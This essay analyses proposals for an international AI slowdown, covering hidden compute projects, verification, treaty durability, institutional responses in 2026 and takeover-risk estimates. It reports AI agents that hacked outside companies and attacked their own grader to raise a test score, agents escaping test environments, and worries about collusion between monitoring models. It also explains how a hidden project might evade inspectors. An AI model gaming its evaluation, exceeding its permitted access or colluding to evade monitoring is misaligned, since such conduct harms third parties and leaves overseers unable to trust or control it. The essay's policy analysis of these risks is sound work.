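The AI Futures Project worked through a case in which China's government hides a project beneath a hydroelectric power station and supplies it with smuggled chips. The project has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100s. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half for AI research, so the hidden project has about one two-hundredth of the world's research compute. Alexander reports that a project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need "somewhere north of a decade" to set off an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage.

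The deal in *AI 2040* takes full effect when superintelligence is only about a year away at racing speed, yet the hidden project seems to need until about 2044 to reach it. A reader on the forum LessWrong asked why one year's work would take more than ten years, especially when legal projects have to publish their algorithms. One of the scenario's authors replied in the AI Futures Project's discussion thread that compute is a key driver of progress and the hidden project has very little.

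This reply depends heavily on the value of compute, as a rough calculation shows. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the same rule works in reverse, a project with 200 times less compute would take about 40 years to do one year's work. An estimate of 14 years would then allow for a lot of help from published research. But if ten times as much compute only doubled the speed, the same project would need just five years. The project could also be larger. If it had 1.5% of the world's chips in 2029, or 3 million, the original rule would give about 12 years without help from published research.

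A government might also use its legal data centres to help the hidden one. In one common form of training, a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. A legal data centre could produce the attempts, which would look like ordinary use, and the hidden one could train the model on those that succeeded. Inspectors would therefore have to watch what happened to a model's outputs as well as what the chips were doing.

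A hidden project would be harder to sustain because chips wear out. One critic of the plan believed that most chips fail after about five years of use. If so, a project that lasted more than a decade would need a secret supply of new chips while inspectors watched the factories.

Kokotajlo argues that anyone who thinks a hidden project could succeed within two years should be even more worried about the present race. If a hidden project's few chips were enough, the leading companies could reach superintelligence within months. This is a good reply to people who cite hidden projects as a reason to race, but it does not make an agreement easier to enforce. If a small project could succeed that quickly, both the race and the agreement would be extremely dangerous.

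Kokotajlo also thinks Plan A deals with a hidden project better than a halt would. The open projects can go fast enough to stay ahead of it, although it would probably copy some of their progress. In a halt, it would catch up while the other projects were stopped.

The AI Futures Project has run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Three or four ended with a worldwide shutdown and a secret project in the United States, China or both. These were only games, but they suggest that governments might be tempted to cheat even after agreeing that AI was dangerous.

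### Better algorithms

Even a perfect inspection of large data centres could miss a dangerous system, because better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips that such a system needs. Alexander accepts that once an ordinary university's computers can train one, an agreement between countries that distrust each other becomes impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered machines.

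One reader compared algorithms with encryption software, which the United States tried and failed to keep from spreading abroad in the 1990s. Unlike enriched uranium, which inspectors can find, an algorithm can be emailed to another country. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects the crucial discovery to come from people experimenting with small models. After that, he thinks, tens of thousands of groups around the world could probably train a superintelligence.

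The main reply is that most algorithmic improvements help only developers with a lot of compute. Some improvements do little for small models but help large ones a lot, and others require huge experiments to discover or test. A commenter in the AI Futures Project's thread estimated that about 90% of progress depends on scale, but gave no source.

A great deal depends on that figure. MIRI's treaty proposal cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. If that continued for ten years, and small projects benefited only from the part that did not depend on scale (measured logarithmically), the results would be:

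| Share of progress that depends on scale | Reduction in the compute a small project needs after ten years |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3 times |
| 50% | About 240 times |
| None | About 59,000 times |

At 90%, a project with 1/200 of its rivals' compute would remain far behind where they had been ten years earlier, but at 50%, it could do what had once taken all of its rivals' chips. An agreement that slowed research would reduce these numbers, but probably not to zero. The AI Futures Project itself thinks that alignment research will probably improve algorithms as a side effect.

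A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's survey of reactions to Plan A adds that dramatic discoveries that work with little compute have been rare. The commenter would worry more if there were a reason to expect much more effort to go into finding them under the plan. There is such a reason, because by the mid-2030s Plan A would have millions of AI systems as capable as top human experts, and many of them would be doing AI research.

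Governments could make discoveries harder to exploit in secret by favouring algorithms that work well only at a large scale, or by having companies design chips and software together so that the software runs badly on older, hidden chips. One reader proposed using the amount of compute needed to match last year's best models as the main warning sign. It would be easy to track and would show when inspecting large data centres was no longer enough. By then, governments would have to finish the alignment work quickly or try a research ban like the one MIRI proposes, which would be harder to verify.

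### Returning to the starting point

Plan A also includes preparations in case the agreement fails. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* quantifies Davidson's worry that chips built while the agreement held would speed up a renewed race. The world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. Under the AI Futures Project's own rule, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

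*Mutually assured compute destruction* is meant to prevent this. If the deal collapses, each side destroys the data centres the other has built since the deal began, which returns both to roughly the compute they started with. The chips would stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. Each country would also put its new data centres where the other could seize them without attacking its home territory, though the staff would presumably wreck the chips before they were captured. The idea resembles the "mutual assured AI malfunction" that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), except that here both sides agree in advance to make themselves vulnerable.

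This would undo only the growth in chips. People would still know the algorithms they had discovered in the meantime, including any that regulators had judged too dangerous to use.

Forethought doubts that a country could respond in time if another cheated. If an intelligence explosion took a day or two, inspectors who needed several days to notice it would be too late. The cheating country might also copy its new model to a safe place before its data centres were destroyed. Enforcement would be harder still with a third power, such as Europe. If some of Europe's data centres were within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, neither country could stop Europe without the other's help.

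The more basic problem is that a country might choose not to respond to cheating. Under nuclear deterrence, a country refrains from attacking because it expects the victim to retaliate. Here, the victim of cheating has to strike first, knowing it will lose its own data centres in return. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%. If both lost their new data centres, they would be left with the older chips they had stored, of which the United States has 80% and China 8%. China would therefore be further behind after punishing an American breach than before. Both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop each other from quickly rebuilding, and by then these would make up most of the physical economy.

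Kokotajlo replies that the losses are deliberately large, so that no one would destroy data centres over a tariff. A country that expected to lose everything would still do it. He thinks that if a country let a breach pass because the danger seemed small, the world would still be safer than it is now. That is true only if the country judges the danger correctly, and Kokotajlo considers mistakes by regulators the most likely way for Plan A to fail.

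As one remedy, Forethought suggests having highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres automatically if they detect a breach. This would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could wreck much of the world economy. Forethought tentatively prefers the safer alternative of banning new data centres and letting AI improve slowly through better software. If the agreement collapsed, countries would need time to build more chips before they could race at full speed. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable variant of his plan, but worries that new kinds of AI would be harder to control than larger versions of familiar ones. The variant would also help hidden projects, since better software is what they would need.

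### How long agreements last

Alexander uses two nuclear agreements to argue that Plan A should achieve its aims within a decade or two. In 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first START treaty, which reduced their long-range nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The Iran nuclear deal, which Iran and six world powers agreed to in 2015, took effect in January 2016, but the United States withdrew just over two years later, in May 2018.

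Russia suspended New START because of tensions over Ukraine. The United States left the Iran deal after a change of president, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. Better inspection equipment would not have saved either agreement. The START treaties make a ten-year slowdown seem possible, but they give less reason to expect success with a halt that might have to last several decades.

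Nuclear weapons are an imperfect guide, however. One reader of *AI 2040* observed that countries took about 20 years to develop serious nuclear verification, and the technology changed little while they negotiated. AI changes within months, so the details of a treaty could be out of date before anyone signed it.

Other differences from nuclear weapons make an AI agreement more attractive. Kokotajlo points out that a country's AI systems might turn on it, which its nuclear weapons are very unlikely to do. A president could also use superintelligence to become a dictator at home, something a nuclear arsenal doesn't easily allow. So even the leading country has reasons to want limits on AI that didn't apply to nuclear weapons.

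Kokotajlo prefers a comparison with the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War. Officials were in constant contact and adjusted their plans together, even though the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project. This shows that countries can cooperate closely without much trust. But the alliance broke down soon after defeating their common enemy. An agreement on AI could break down too once one side believed it had solved alignment, particularly if the other was not convinced.

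A change of government could have the same effect. In about ten of the AI Futures Project's exercises, the United States and China began by informally agreeing to something like Plan A. These exercises went much better on average than the others, but in roughly two of them the slowdown ended in a misaligned takeover. In one, the players limited how much compute companies could use for AI development but could not see what the companies did with it. Alignment research made little progress over several years, and then a new administration lifted the limits.

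## Whether there is time to respond, and whether institutions use it

Governments would need time to negotiate an agreement on AI, and the hardware for verifying compliance would take a year or two to build. How long they have depends on how fast AI is improving and how much AI itself is speeding up that improvement. Companies and governments reacted to several alarms in 2026, which gives some evidence of how quickly they act and how much they are willing to do.

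### How fast AI is improving

*AI 2027* contains dated, numerical predictions that can be checked against events. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put real progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The team repeated the exercise after publishing Plan A in July and got 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. They had also dropped some older predictions, so the higher figure doesn't prove that progress had sped up.

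The scenario was less accurate about politics. In it, China's government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the team saw no sign that this had happened. Public concern about AI was also lower than in the scenario, according to the survey the team had chosen to measure it.

The closest look at whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses an index that combines many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did in the previous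 year and a half.

That figure is rough. Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply well to messier work. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

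The estimated speed-up also depends heavily on the starting point, so one unusually strong model can easily look like a permanent change of pace. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and it scored about 8 points higher, a gain that had previously taken about six months. Progress appears to have sped up more than fourfold if the new trend begins with Opus 4.6, but less than twofold if it begins one model earlier.

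If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. *AI 2027* gave its fictional company a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, counting only better algorithms. The comparison is therefore loose, but it suggests that events are following the scenario somewhat late.

Google DeepMind reported a different result in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the lab found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's capability index had risen steadily, and when one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, the lab credited extra compute and organisational investment.

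By the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief was giving self-improvement much more credit. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) recounts an interview in which Kavukcuoglu called it a significant factor in the laboratory's stronger competitive position and linked it to faster releases.

The two statements don't necessarily conflict. If AI takes over work that people used to do, it can be a major factor in every advance without making advances come sooner. The October finding deserves more weight for the period it covers, because it rests on measurements, while the head of a laboratory has commercial reasons to sound impressive in an interview. But the finding can't rule out an acceleration since then.

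### When AI might automate its own research

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will automate coding, an important step towards automating AI research. It counts coding as automated once a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Its forecasts assume that nobody slows development down.

Kokotajlo estimates that AI already makes engineers at the leading companies twice as fast, and that the gain (the speedup minus 1) doubles every five months. He equates full automation with a speedup of about 20 times. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so full automation would arrive around the spring of 2028.

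| Current speed-up in coding | Gain doubles every 3.5 months | Gain doubles every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 15 months | 21 months |
| 1.2 times | 23 months | 33 months |

The current speed-up is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees reported an average speed-up of 4 times in April 2026, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. An earlier METR study found 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. As the table shows, starting from 1.2 instead of 2 adds less than a year to the forecast if the gain doubles every 3.5 months, and about a year if it doubles every five months. The forecast depends much more on whether the doubling continues.

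Others on the team are less confident. One estimates a 60% chance of automated coding by January 2030 and an 80% chance by 2035. The team also corrected its model to allow for the time it takes to retrain an AI before it benefits from better algorithms, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely. The team acknowledges that it may have unconsciously chosen numbers that fit what it already believed.

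Lifland estimates that, in an all-out race, about a year would pass between automated coding and AI that could take over. Combined with Kokotajlo's central estimate, this would give governments until about spring 2029, little more than two years, to act. If the slower forecasts are right, they may have a decade.

### How fast governments can act

Legislation is the slowest response. Amodei (2026) writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from an "amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country of geniuses. If METR's central estimate is right and the pace holds, AI would advance as much during two years of lawmaking as it would have in about four years at the earlier rate.

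According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), federal AI legislation had largely stalled by November 2026. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, and their leaders want a bill, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. If he blocks it, a law might have to wait for his successor in 2029, about when time would run out by Kokotajlo's estimate.

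States have moved faster. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and that similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. These laws can make dangers easier to see, but they don't limit AI capabilities.

Governments can also act through executive orders and existing powers, which take days or weeks. Most of what they did in 2026 took this form.

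### Responses in 2026

| Date | Step | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for the option of a pause | Nothing |
| June | Trump's executive order on access to new models | Nothing, since the framework is voluntary |
| 12 June | Export controls on Anthropic's models | Anthropic withdrew two models until 1 July |
| 28 July | "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nothing |
| September | Amodei's first essay on pacing | Anthropic committed itself to admitting outside evaluators |
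| 26 September | US–China agreement on an incident channel | The two countries agreed to set one up |
| 29 September | White House accord | Nothing enforceable |
| 9 November | Paris Call | Nothing enforceable |
| 30 November | Altman and Brockman's proposed limits | Nothing |
| 30 November | Anthropic's delay and waiting period | Anthropic imposed them on itself |

The release of Mythos changed what Amodei asked of governments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he then warned of growing biological risks and "serious AI autonomy risks". He wanted mandatory tests for loss of control and automated research, as well as for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Trump's executive order had asked for much less, calling on companies to voluntarily let the government examine their best models up to 30 days before release.

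In early June, Anthropic also argued that people should be able to slow or pause AI development if necessary (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Its research institute would help build the systems needed for a credible slowdown. Anthropic did not offer to stop alone because, according to Quartz (2026), it argued that another company would then take the lead and nobody would gain time for wider deliberation. A credible slowdown would require several leading laboratories in different countries to stop on the same terms and verify that the others had stopped.

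OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments should decide the rules, instead of companies acting alone. The two positions are compatible, but each gives a company a reason to wait for somebody else to act. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, agreed with Anthropic's warning but said Anthropic had understated both the risks and the "extraordinary barriers" to controlling them.

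On 12 June the Commerce Department used its existing export-control powers to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, two days after Axios reported Amodei's call for the government to block dangerous AI. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, argues that these interventions amount to licensing in practice.

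This was the strongest act of the year, but it lasted less than three weeks, and it restricted who could use finished models without limiting what Anthropic could train next.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, and their targets included the AI companies Hugging Face and Modal Labs. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm that attacked targets nobody had told it to attack. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the system grading it. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small.

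The incident is a clear warning shot, though far less frightening than Alexander's comparison, the September 11 attacks. The agents were acting to get a better score on their task, which fits what Barak calls bounded misalignment. But Barak also expected that developers could use one model to monitor another without much fear of collusion, which is harder to rely on when agents will sacrifice themselves for a group.

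The reaction was quick. Axios reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. Altman later said that AI development might have to slow down to give society time to prepare for some of the new capabilities.

A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. It had over 1,100 signatures by that afternoon, according to The AI Daily Brief, and later passed 1,300. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Amodei. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, compared an intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and called for companies to coordinate.

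The letter's central complaint was that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace" AI development. It asked governments to help build those tools and did not commit the signatories' employers to using them. This made it easier for people from competing companies to sign, since they could agree that the tools should exist without agreeing on when to use them.

In January 2026, Amodei called a substantial slowdown untenable, but in his September essay he wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He cited the July incident and argued that AI progress had accelerated sharply since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

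Amodei proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them with the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with governments helping where competition law might prevent such an agreement. Finally, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian countries.

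Amodei accepts the objection that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers very little, because models then could barely deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Current models can do both, so researchers now have realistic failures to study, and even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good reason to slow down now, but it leaves open how anyone would know when the slowdown had lasted long enough.

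In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders would have had little chance of finding this without access.

The review also shows two limits of the arrangement. It appeared almost four months after the date it assessed. If Anthropic was working at twice its earlier pace, it would have made nearly eight months' worth of progress at the old rate by then. Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential information. METR could publish its main conclusions, but it says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that this evidence might help other developers speed up. That is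 a sensible reason for secrecy during a race, but the redactions mean the public and rival companies have to take much of METR's judgement on trust.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported on 26 September that the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) adds that they created a regular dialogue and planned another high-level exchange by November. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), by three researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that the summit between Trump and Xi ended without a formal AI agreement.

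On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that, besides a hotline, the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before companies deploy them and how to keep people in charge of them (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, the November round had not yet taken place, and neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

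A hotline could still be valuable. If an AI escaped from one country's laboratory and attacked systems in the other, a prompt explanation might prevent a military response. The hotline would also give officials who may later have to negotiate limits some experience of working together. But a government can warn its rival about an accident and still develop AI as fast as before.

On 29 September, leading AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the accord advocated industry-wide measures similar to Anthropic's outside evaluators.

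The accord gained deadlines in December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These commitments are more definite than the original promises, but they are still voluntary. The auditors could provide some of the information needed for an agreement to slow down.

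The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came out on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, the two governments whose agreement matters most, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

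On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The proposal goes further than OpenAI's position in June because it concerns capability itself and would give companies a part in setting the limits.

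They also suggested a way to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A lower score means a better prediction.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. A model can become much better at difficult tasks this way without predicting text any better, so it could become more dangerous while staying within the limit.

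This is a strong objection to the yardstick, though not to limits in general. More broadly, every available measure is disputed. METR's figures for Anthropic alone range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, so under a rule that capped progress at 1.5 times that pace, the company could be well within the limit or far beyond it, depending on the figure used. Lorica raises the related problem of how regulators would define AI-driven self-improvement.

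### What Anthropic did alone

Amodei published his second essay on the same day as OpenAI's proposal. In it, he suggested five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a wider effort to pace AI development. He also announced two delays that Anthropic had imposed on itself, which are the closest thing on record to a restraint on development.

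One is a waiting period of 14 days between when Anthropic finishes a new advanced model and when it uses that model to help build more capable successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) points out that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days. Opus 4.6 and Mythos appeared 61 days apart. At that interval, a 14-day wait would keep a new model out of such work for about a quarter of the time before the next one arrived, and a 60-day wait for nearly all of it. The AI Futures Project proposed a domestic rule with a nine-month wait.

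Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the two-week period, and he is right that even a short one stops a new model from immediately improving the next. But two weeks gives evaluators very little time to find a hidden flaw. METR needed eleven weeks for its assessment.

The other delay is to *pretraining*, the first main stage of training a model. Anthropic has postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if its safety work is not ready. It says no incident prompted this. It used the extra time to move staff to security and to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Those fixes are good evidence that even a short delay can be useful, and that the systems needed a lot of work.

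Anthropic can cancel both delays. The company went public in November, and its shares had fallen below their initial price the week before the announcement. The Straits Times sees the difference between 14 days and the 60–90 days Amodei recommended as a sign of commercial pressure. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

Dario Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Suspicion is understandable when a company asks the government to impose its own rules on its competitors. But any company that wants limits for everyone has to ask for them publicly, and critics can always call the request self-serving. One way for a company to show it is sincere is to accept a disadvantage before its rivals do, and Anthropic has done this to a small extent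 with its delays.

### Quick reactions without a limit

The record is evidence against the pessimistic view that nobody in a race will react until it is too late. OpenAI paused its training. Employees of rival companies signed the same letter within a week of the disclosure, and the United States and China agreed on a channel within ten weeks. In *AI 2027*, American diplomats ignore China's overtures in August 2027, when AI does most of the research. The real talks started almost a year earlier, when AI was less advanced.

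Leaders also changed their minds. Within eight months, Amodei went from calling a slowdown untenable to asking for one, and Altman and Brockman now propose limits on capability. Sleepwalk bias leads forecasters to leave out this kind of change. The July incident did almost no damage, so a catastrophe does not seem necessary to make people act.

A pessimist can reply that most of these reactions required little sacrifice. Signing a letter or agreeing to set up a hotline does not slow a company down. Where a step did require sacrifice, it was small or temporary: models off the market for 19 days, a six-week delay to a training run, and a two-week wait where Amodei had recommended two or three months. No government has limited how capable a model may become, and no company has accepted such a limit in an agreement with its rivals. Development continued throughout, and at Anthropic it was probably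 faster than before.

This is a serious problem for optimists who trust that institutions will act once a danger becomes visible. The danger became visible, and the people best placed to judge it said that AI development might have to slow down. Institutions mostly responded by gathering information and making plans. That might be the sensible first stage, since officials cannot enforce a limit that nobody knows how to measure. But if AI automates coding by the spring of 2028, governments do not have several years for this stage.

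The European Union may be the first to test whether a warning shot can lead to penalties. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies have disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026) reports that the Commission has had the power since August to restrict models and fine their developers. Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research puts these tests outside the Commission's authority.

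In January 2027, Anthropic also has to choose between starting its next training run and extending the delay, the White House has to publish its minimum standards, and a new Congress can take up legislation. For optimists, the important result would be a rule that still binds the leading companies when following it means falling behind their competitors.

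## How strategists compare the options in numbers

People who want to reduce the risk from AI have to decide how to divide their effort between winning an international agreement and preparing for a world without one. Strategists have made at least three systematic comparisons of the options. One ranks broad strategies under different conditions, and the others estimate the chance of a misaligned takeover under specific plans.

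### Which conditions favour which strategy

In December 2024, three researchers compared three strategies. *Cooperative development* relies on regulation and international agreements to keep trustworthy developers ahead, so that defences such as better cybersecurity spread before dangerous AI does. *Strategic advantage* means that one country, or a few allies, builds aligned AI before its rivals do. A *global moratorium* slows or stops the most advanced development everywhere until researchers know how to make it safe.

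The researchers asked how two unknowns should affect the choice. One was the time until AI can do any job a person can do remotely, which they varied from about three years to more than thirty. The other was the difficulty of alignment. At the easy end of their scale, today's alignment methods keep working up to superintelligence. At the hard end, any sufficiently capable system built with deep learning, the technique behind current AI, ends up seeking power whatever its developers do.

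| Time left | Alignment is easy | Alignment is moderately hard | Alignment is very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if time is extremely short | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development with closer oversight, or strategic advantage | Moratorium |
| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

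If transformative AI is decades away, regulators and alignment researchers have time to catch up, even if alignment is hard. If it is only a few years away and alignment is easy, the main dangers are criminals and hostile states, and a single strong project might hold off both. If alignment is very hard, it makes no difference who builds transformative AI first, because nobody could control it.

Kokotajlo's forecast that AI will automate coding by about 2028 corresponds to the top row, which does not include cooperative development. Yet most of what governments did in 2026, such as promoting audits and incident reporting, falls under cooperative development.

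The chart shows the best strategy for a known difficulty of alignment, but nobody knows how hard alignment is. One objection is that even a modest chance of very hard alignment favours a moratorium. Suppose that a moratorium would lower the chance of a good outcome by 5 percentage points if alignment is easy, because of the delay and political conflict, and raise it by 45 points if alignment is very hard. A moratorium would then improve the overall chance of a good outcome if the probability of very hard alignment were above 5/(5 + 45), or 10%, so someone who thought alignment was 85% likely to be easy and 15% likely to be very hard should still favour one.

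This objection is sound if the moratorium would work. Suppose instead that it worked only one time in five, achieved nothing when it failed, and still lost 5 points whenever alignment was easy. The chance of very hard alignment would then have to be about 36% to justify it. The researchers thought a moratorium would be the hardest of the three strategies to bring about and cooperative development the easiest. They left this out of the chart by assuming that all three were possible and that the reader had no prior preference. The chart therefore shows how time and difficulty should shift a preference, but not which strategy is best overall.

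The researchers also compared how easily governments could change course. Governments can turn cooperative development into a moratorium by gradually tightening the rules. A country that has gone all out for strategic advantage will find it much harder to switch, because it will have intensified the race and given its rivals reasons to distrust it. Governments could also move from a moratorium to cooperative development, although faster chips might have accumulated in the meantime. This favours starting with cooperative development when a government is unsure which option is best, provided someone would notice in time that it was failing.

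### Estimates of takeover risk

Greenblatt (2025) described five situations, from strong political will to almost none, and estimated the chance of an AI takeover in each.

| Greenblatt's plan | Who is willing to act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments | Spend about 10 years on safety during a slow takeoff |
| B | The American government | Secure a lead of 1–3 years and use it for safety |
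| C | The leading AI company | Spend a lead of 2–9 months on alignment |
| D | A small team inside a company | Use limited compute to get safety research out of AI systems |
| E | Almost nobody | Try to build political will |

His estimates of takeover risk range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. The plans are more useful as advice on what to do at each level of political will than as options for one person to choose from, since no researcher can decide that governments will cooperate.

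Greenblatt's Plan C requires the leading company to have a lead long enough to be useful, and recent evidence suggests that it may not. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading laboratories would be three to nine months apart. According to Hamamoto, the AI Futures Project later checked its predictions for 2025 and found that the gap was about zero to two months. Even a two-month lead would only just reach the bottom of Greenblatt's range.

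Greenblatt later helped write *AI 2040*, which labels somewhat different plans with similar letters. Its Plan D, for example, is a race in which companies spend at least 1% of their resources on safety. Lifland compared these plans in a supplement, *Comparing Possible Plans*, and Hamamoto reproduces the results.

| Plan in *AI 2040* | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that the plan happens |
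|---|---|---|---|
| A: negotiated slowdown | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China's projects | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company slows down | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland made the estimates in the two middle columns. He assumed that someone attempts each plan from early 2029, and gave his median across better and worse ways of carrying it out. The last column shows the range of estimates from five of the scenario's authors. All five consider a race the most likely outcome. Larsen gives it a 50% chance, Kokotajlo and Romeo Dean 30% each, Greenblatt 28% and Lifland 25%.

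Plan A's advantage comes from the much greater safety effort it would allow. Lifland expects about 200 researcher-years of safety work in a race and a million under Plan A, which would also provide about 200,000 times as much compute for safety.

Avoiding a takeover is not enough for a great future, since a dictator might control the aligned AI or the race might lead to a world war. If every great future requires avoiding a misaligned takeover, then a great future follows in 58% of the cases where Plan A avoids a takeover, compared with 40% for Plan D. Lifland thinks sabotage is 5 points more likely than domestic regulation to prevent a takeover, but gives both plans the same 25% chance of a great future. On these numbers, a government that adds sabotage to regulation does not improve its chance of a great future, and it takes on a greater risk of war.

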